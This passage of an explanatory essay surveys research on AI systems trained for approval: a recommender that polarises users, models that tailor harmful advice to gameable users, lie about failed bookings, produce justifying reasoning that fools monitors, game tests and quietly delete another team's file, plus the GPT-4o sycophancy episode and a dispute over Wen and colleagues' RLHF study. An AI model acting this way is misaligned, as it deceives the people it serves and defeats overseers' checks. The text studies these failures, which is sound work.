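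Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each receive 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research about social media, that articles from the opposing side make a partisan user more partisan. A right-wing article is therefore unlikely to get a click from this user, but it raises the chance that she will click on left-wing articles later, up to 75 per cent.

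A recommender trained with Q-learning learned the strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It spent the second quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, and the second half showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no effective way to polarise the centrist user and followed her initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training data.

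Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the strongly left-wing user to the 75 per cent limit. The expected number of clicks would be 0.8 from those eight articles and 16.5 from the other 22, or 17.3 in total. If the recommender showed her only left-wing articles, the expected total would be 12.

The tampering may have earned the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared its strategy with a crude alternative that recommends articles at random for the first third of a session, then sticks with whichever source has done best. The alternative earned similar rewards, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. The alternative may have succeeded partly by polarising users accidentally, since its random phase also shows them opposing articles. Either way, an algorithm that searches for the highest reward can settle on a harmful strategy that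 earns only slightly more.

Their test for exploitation would be hard to use on the panel's model. If answers could not affect reflection, neither selective framing nor better reasoning would gain approval, so the test would flag both.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that does best. This resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and it could reveal an incentive to influence evaluators beyond a single verdict. The parallel is an inference, since their learners were tiny and had no human readers.

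In a hypothetical case, the developer runs two versions for six months, each with its own panel. Version A often remarks that no moral argument survives every objection. At first the remark irritates members a little, and approval drops from 65 to 64 per cent. Over the months, the remark also makes them less demanding, until they approve 70 per cent of version A's answers. Version B never makes the remark, and its panel still approves 65 per cent.

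At any moment, version A's panel would approve slightly more answers if they left out the remark, so training on separate verdicts should weaken the habit. But a developer who compares the two versions after six months would keep version A and might well believe that it reasons better. Whether training or this selection between versions has the stronger effect depends on their relative speed. In the unit tests, selection had more effect when it acted often and on many learners.

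Each version's present policy is correlated with its past behaviour, so version A benefits from everything its panel read before the final week, even if the developer looks only at that week's verdicts. Using the same panel for both versions would remove most of this advantage, because version B would benefit equally from any leniency that version A had produced. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, applies the same principle by rotating learners between environments.

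### How much pressure it takes

For influence within the week, the main uncertainty is how far training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. The usual penalty for departing from the starting policy limits this optimisation pressure. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the starting probability of answer $a$ and $r(a)$ its expected approval. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

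where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the best policy exactly:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

An answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with approval. A smaller $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure.

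Suppose 97 per cent of the model's answers on pig experiments are initially ordinary, 2 per cent are better-reasoned and 1 per cent are selectively framed. The panel approves them at invented rates of 60, 65 and 75 per cent respectively. With $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the ratio of better-reasoned to ordinary answers by $e^{0.05/0.05}\approx2.7$, and the ratio of selectively framed to ordinary answers by $e^{0.15/0.05}\approx20$. The relative weights are then 0.97, 0.054 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total gives the shares in the table, which also shows results for weaker and stronger pressure.

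| Kind of answer | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Better-reasoned | 2% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Selectively framed | 1% | 4% | 16% | 94% |
| Expected approval | 60.3% | 60.8% | 62.7% | 74.1% |

Mild pressure helps both kinds of answer, and most answers would be unchanged if the developer stopped at $\beta=0.1$. Between $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.02$, selective framing becomes dominant. Approval, the developer's main measure of progress, rises at every stage and so does not reveal this shift.

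In this example, the share of better-reasoned answers peaks at just under 5 per cent, when $\beta$ is about 0.04, and then falls as selectively framed answers displace everything else. Under strong enough pressure, any kind of answer that earns less than the highest approval becomes rarer, even if it is better than what the model produced at first. If the panel approved better-reasoned answers most often, the same pressure would make them dominate.

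The score gap matters as much as the optimisation pressure. If selective framing scored only a hundredth of a percentage point higher than ordinary answers, then even at $\beta=0.02$ training would raise its odds relative to them by only about half a per cent.

The starting share matters too, but even a very small share can grow substantially. If only one answer in 10,000 were selectively framed, and ordinary answers made up the difference, the formula would still give selective framing 13 per cent of answers at $\beta=0.02$. But the formula describes the ideal result of training, whereas an actual algorithm learns from the answers it samples. At that starting rate, a run of 5,000 samples would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no selectively framed answers, in which case training could not reinforce selective framing directly. Training can still make it more common indirectly,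 if rewards for related habits, such as telling patients' stories, carry over to it.

### Whether the model has to want approval

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model can learn to maximise approval without wanting it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it preferred getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward.

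Turner does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations may have had nothing to do with reward. He limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards without planning in a model of the world. The panel's loop, as described here, uses a method of this type.

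On this view, a model that dwells on patients whom a treatment saved may just have learned a habit of dwelling on patients, without any notion of a panel, a vote or a reward. This is a good objection to some predictions, such as that the model will try to tamper with the vote count as soon as it can.

This objection is weaker against the prediction that the model will steer, because training can select for steering that the model doesn't intend. The formula for the new policy includes starting probabilities and approval rates but no term for the model's intent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about programming in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model can cheat by always adding a marker that skips difficult tests, without ever reasoning about how its work will be scored.

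The difference between a habit and a goal matters when conditions change. Suppose the developer appoints a new panel that dislikes emotional stories and admires statistics. A model with a habit of telling patients' stories would keep telling them until further training changed it, while a model that worked out what its evaluators liked could switch to selective statistics at once. The habit may also be harder to detect from the model's reasoning, which need not mention the panel.

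Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for the more adaptable kind of model. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model's work rewards a certain coding style, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other set, the two styles are swapped. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards more often than the other copy does, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

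The researchers applied this method to successive stages of a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The difference in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning. The difference stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

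In one case from a late stage of capability training, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. This comes close to seeking reward independently of the task, although Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that pursues it for some other purpose. Their results suggest that sensitivity to evaluators can grow during training even if it is absent at the start. The results concern automatic graders and mostly coding tasks, so a human panel's verdicts could affect a model's moral arguments differently.

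### Equal opportunities, unequal cheating

Models given the same opportunity to cheat do so at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

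Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Steering a panel is subtler, and a model's rate of cheating may not predict its rate of steering. The developers also trained these models differently, so the models may have had different incentives during training. Still, the cheating rates range from under 1 to over 60 per cent, so the existence of a shortcut probably does not by itself determine whether a model will take it.

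The same model can also behave differently in different settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a cheat by a teammate that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

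The effect carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, as 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. If selective framing spreads in the same way, a developer who shows the panel's model its earlier approved answers as examples could make framing more common without further training.

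## What training on user feedback did to language models

Vaid's agents could cheat an automatic check without influencing anyone, but a model rewarded for approval has to win over whoever rates it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The simulated users rated replies immediately, without the panel's week of reading and discussion, so they were much weaker evaluators. The experiments still show what kinds of influence models can learn when they are rewarded only for approval, and how well some common safeguards work.

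### Training on simulated ratings

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Williams and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 128,000 opening prompts for four kinds of conversation, covering 28 narrower settings such as gambling or hotel reservations.

| Conversation | Settings | Opening prompts | What the model learned to do |
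|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage a harmful habit the user wants to indulge |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | Conceal that a booking has failed |
| Advice on an action | 8 | 25,600 | Leave out the risks of something harmful |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user's politics |

In each round, the model had a new batch of conversations, and a language model playing the user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-scoring sixteenth thumbs down. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO suits these ratings because it doesn't require pairs of answers to the same question. The next round used the updated model. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising, and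 the researchers examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one.

The researchers' instructions specified what the simulated users would like to hear. In one setting, the user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. Feedback is gameable if a chatbot can make it positive by harmful or misleading means, and the researchers made it gameable on purpose. The experiments therefore test whether training leads a model to exploit gameable feedback, but they don't measure how many real people would reward such replies.

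### What the model learned in each kind of conversation

Before training, the model behaved acceptably except in some of its advice on risky actions and its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because safety training had left few harmful replies for KTO to reinforce. They suggest that KTO is good at learning which slight changes to harmless replies raise the score.

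In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. It told other users that their drinking or violence was reasonable.

In the booking conversations, the reservation software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, try to talk users out of the trip, or ask for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

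In the simulation, users asked for advice on an action they were undecided about, such as trying online bingo to relax after work. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to omit the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This comes closest to selective framing, since the model changed users' decisions partly by what it left out. But the simulation guaranteed that harmful choices would feel good, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

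On political questions, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question's phrasing and learned to endorse it, however extreme.

Some of these habits carried over to other kinds of conversation. A model trained only on advice about actions also lied consistently about failed bookings. Harmful behaviour rose sharply too when the researchers trained three versions of Gemma 2. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

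Williams and colleagues classify all of this as gaming rather than tampering, because they think the model exploits what users already reward without changing the users in a deeper or more lasting way. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about answers that change a reader's standards over a week, as in Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

### Targeting a small minority

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would give a chatbot a low rating for encouraging the addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users rewarded such encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded appropriate advice and were described as independent or open to change. The model read the user's profile before replying, much as a commercial chatbot can consult stored notes on a user.

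Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of examples, from a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users, a restaurant owner called Pedro has gone three days without methamphetamine and is afraid that he will lose his job because of exhaustion. The model told him to take a small hit when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when it described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

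Invented ratings show why this behaviour earns the most reward.

| Reply | Rating from a gameable user | Rating from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the habit | 9 | 2 |
| Gives sound advice | 3 | 8 |

With 2 per cent of users gameable, sound advice for everyone earns an average of 7.90, and encouragement for everyone earns 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users earns

$$0.98\times 8+0.02\times 9=8.02.$$

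The average rises by only 0.12 points, but the two replies differ by 6 points for a gameable user, so each such user gives training a strong signal.

The model can only target people it can identify. With these ratings, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable. Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of clue, using an even mix of gameable and other users. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when profiles described users as gullible. The researchers suspect the word "gullible" made the model more careful.

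In another version there were no profiles, and the opening messages contained little information about which users were gameable. The model struggled to identify gameable users when it had only one reply, but not when it had two. In a further test, both groups of users sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. Harmful replies appeared in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

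A model usually has no information about the individual annotators a developer pays to rate its answers, so it can learn what works on annotators in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues regard this as an important protection, but they add that it weakens when annotators talk to the model themselves. Researchers dispute how far annotators' feedback misleads models in practice.

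The panel that judges answers on pig experiments talks to the model during its week. A member who keeps asking about patients reveals what matters to them, as does one who asks how the pigs live. The model can tailor its answers to each of them, and training will reinforce whichever adjustments win votes. Anonymity wouldn't remove the weaknesses that all evaluators share, such as the panel's lack of time to find every objection. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on experiments that trained language models on user feedback, Carroll points out that a model can learn about such weaknesses from the feedback alone.

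### Why average test scores missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user says they like it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

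One reason is that a quiz question contains none of the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Even a test using realistic therapy conversations could miss it if the tester looked only at the average. Suppose the model harms every gameable user and nobody else. Among 1,000 typical users, 20 would receive harmful advice, and the model would still score 98 per cent for safe replies. A tester who knew to examine the gameable users separately would find that every reply to them was harmful.

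Approval of the panel's answers could hide steering in the same way. If the model frames its case selectively only when a panel has shown an interest in patients, an audit with a different panel, or none, may find nothing unusual.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried to remedy this by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. The examples came from two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. They did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. In therapy conversations, the harm largely remained but the model's scores on the public tests improved, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

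The researchers also tried using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tested a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and plenty of harmful behaviour remained.

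In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking. In Carroll's example, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the model replies that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. Users would eventually have discovered that a booking didn't exist, but they might never suspect that the advice about subtitles covered up an error.

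Filtering failed in two ways. The judge missed subtle discouragement and omissions in the booking and action-advice conversations, even though, for the booking conversations, the researchers had shown it the error and told it that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the judge had accepted. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings, training can make the model much more indulgent than anything in the filtered data.

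Carroll compares removing manipulation to whack-a-mole, because removing one form leaves the incentive for another. A filter for false statements would also miss selectively framed answers about pig experiments. Removing those answers would require a judge who knows what a fair account of the experiments includes.

### Reasoning that came to justify the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models had not used a scratchpad during training, so training had not directly rewarded their reasoning, but it still changed. When Pedro's profile described him as dependent, the model reasoned that he needed to keep his job, that methamphetamine was the only way to do so, and that a therapist had a duty to help him feel hopeful. It also planned not to mention the drug's harm to him.

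Almost all the model's reasoning appealed to the user's own good. To make such reasoning as hard as possible, the researchers wrote a profile in which thousands of doctors are certain that the user will die painfully if he takes methamphetamine. The model usually concluded that the doctors were wrong, and in one case it misread the profile and reasoned that he would die without the drug. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Yet when the researchers asked the model in general terms whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, it said no.

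The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of constructing arguments for a conclusion one already favours. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. The researchers also used extreme scratchpad instructions, because gentler ones had produced only vague reasoning. They told the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation.

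In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found the same pattern when the model wrote out its reasoning throughout training. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for one kind of behaviour, such as recommending immediate payoffs, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and reinterpreted them to justify doing so. A monitoring model of the same size sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

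A panel that asks to see the model's reasoning to detect steering could face the same problem. Reasoning that favours the conclusion is a further argument for it, which the panel would read before voting.

### Larger models, longer conversations and real people

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four kinds of conversation and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users, who made up half of the total, than it treated the rest. They then ranked the models by size and by this difference. A correlation of +1 between the rankings would mean that they match exactly, and −1 would mean that one is the reverse of the other.

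| Conversation | Correlation between size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on an action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer as therapists but more harmful as general advisers. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice conversations step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy conversations only after they also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed which users were gameable. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and acting on someone's desire for validation.

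Panel members usually show what they are like through their writing and questions, with no explicit warning. In this respect, the panel's feedback loop looks more like the conversations in which larger models did worse.

Safety training protected against harmful behavior in therapy talk. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of that size showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues think their learning algorithm also helped. It compares several replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces replies the model already tends to produce. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, picks conversations with extreme scores from a large pool, so one unusual harmful reply can enter the training data.

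Tests before training gave little warning of later harm. Three versions of the model Qwen1.5, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with no measurable difference in harm between gameable users and other users. By the end of training, the 4-billion version treated gameable users worse than even the smallest versions did. Of seven safety benchmarks, only one, for sycophancy, strongly predicted which models would become harmful, and only in the advice conversations.

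All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the most capable ones. The conversations were also short, whereas influence on a panel would build up over a week. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. They expect better algorithms to make long-term manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but these experiments provide no evidence of it.

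Simulated users are another weakness. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models' conversations with real people to their conversations with users played by a language model. The models were more sycophantic than the real people, but from their first response the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. This bias may have mattered less in the study by Williams and colleagues, who told their simulated users what to reward. Ratings from such users are still a poor guide to how often real people would reward flattery or bad advice. Williams and colleagues ruled out an experiment with real people as expensive and ethically doubtful, since it would have meant training a chatbot on the reactions of people with addictions.

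### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o added a reward based on users' ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's early assessment was that the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

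The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

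The trial with users was poor protection because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If training makes a model better at pleasing users, a trial that measures how pleased users are will register this as an improvement. Similarly, a developer can't check the panel's model for steering by asking whether a second panel approves of its answers.

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because it was widespread. If the model had flattered only the 2 per cent of users most likely to reward it, two days of monitoring might not have revealed the problem. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

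### How real users rated conversations that could mislead them

The largest body of evidence from real users comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Its paper *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers had a language model look for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was letting the AI make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions.

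Moderate and severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. In the cases involving moral judgment, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a firm verdict. Users rarely objected. They had usually asked for the verdict, so these cases differ from ones where a model sets out to change someone's mind.

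To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe warning signs got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training a model directly on those ratings would give it some incentive to produce more such conversations. But users who rate conversations may not be typical, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

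Training on a reward model's scores instead of raw ratings may weaken the incentive to produce such conversations. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best reply from increasingly large groups. Users apparently preferred replies that took over their judgment, but choosing from more replies with the reward model made such replies neither much more nor much less common among those selected.

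Ratings were well below average when conversations contained signs that users had acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then said that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Most of those users showed no regret and went on believing what Claude had confirmed.

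These ratings don't test reflection directly, because the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Still, they suggest that giving people time helps most when something happens to show them that the advice was bad. Someone who sends a hurtful message soon gets a reply that may reveal the mistake, but a panel member who accepts a one-sided case for pig experiments may spend the whole week without seeing anything that exposes it.

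## What happens when evaluators cannot check the answer

In 2017, a robot hand misled the people judging it because they could see it from only one angle. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training the robot with human comparisons. A person repeatedly watched two video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and the robot learned to do whatever a model of those choices scored highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

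The same method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Anyone can see whether a figure has flipped, but judging a grasp requires a sense of depth, which is hard to get from a single view. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the hand earned approval without learning the fine motor skills needed to handle objects.

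The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. This was easy because they knew what the evaluators were missing, but the developer of the panel's loop may not know what the panel's members are missing.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looks for a similar effect in language models. It uses two tasks with known answers to compare what evaluators approved with what was correct.

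In the reading task, a model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator had the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time for most people to read the whole passage.

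In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, evaluators judged each model's answers to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one that predicted people's ratings of arguments about similar passages and one that predicted preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

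| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the errors were. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

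Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the row, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result can't be explained by a few gullible people.

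Wen and colleagues then read the answers to see what had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible, such as precise statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained version also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were consistent, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed at once.

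The trained programming model wrote denser code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

For comparison, the researchers also rewarded other models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the first models' errors more convincing.

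### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute Wen and colleagues' description of their training as standard practice. If that description were accurate, the result would be a warning about how developers ordinarily train models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the last of whom also worked on the user-feedback experiments, accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' study shows how often ordinary training with paid annotators makes models act on that incentive.

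Researchers who had meant to build on the study used its code to train models on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each favoured one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98 per cent of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

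The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6 per cent of stories in the training set and 86.4 per cent in the validation set. It is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 95 and 92 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full story.

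The reward model never received the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The model in training could seldom identify the right answer, and doing so would have earned it little reward. It could therefore improve its score almost only by making its arguments more plausible.

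Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, giving both the model and the reward model the full stories. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to ask for a critical assessment of the evidence. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50 per cent. The training curve in their appendix shows a different range, from 36 to 70 per cent.

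A further run complicates the explanation. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Training run | Stories | Model and instructions | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original | Cut short, hidden from the reward model | Original | Fell slightly |
| Partial repair | Cut short, hidden from the reward model | New | Stayed near chance |
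| Full repair | Complete for both | New | Rose to 72% |

The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference to how much the model learned. But accuracy no longer fell in the partial repair, so cutting the stories was not enough to cause the drop. Either the newer model or the new instructions prevented it, and the researchers didn't test which.

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and the partial repair eliminated it under that definition. Wen and colleagues measured a broader effect in people, a rise in approval without a matching rise in correctness. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward climbs may still be learning to sound right. Testing whether it misleads anyone would require human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

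They also did not retrain models with the other reading reward or on the programming task. Each corrected reading run had used eight specialised processors for about three days, a lot for an academic budget. They argue that the other reward model has the same defect because it never saw the story either. For programming, they only inspected the data and found that the code cut off 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

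### The original researchers' reply

Chandna and colleagues published their criticism alongside a response from the original team. The team says the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because the study was meant to show what happens under flawed supervision. They did not instruct the models to deceive people, give them examples of deception or explicitly reward it. They also argue that fooling a reward model differs enough from fooling people that the effect on people counts as unintended.

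They defend the setup as realistic, arguing that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts and that popular training software often truncates such texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that others might set a different threshold for it.

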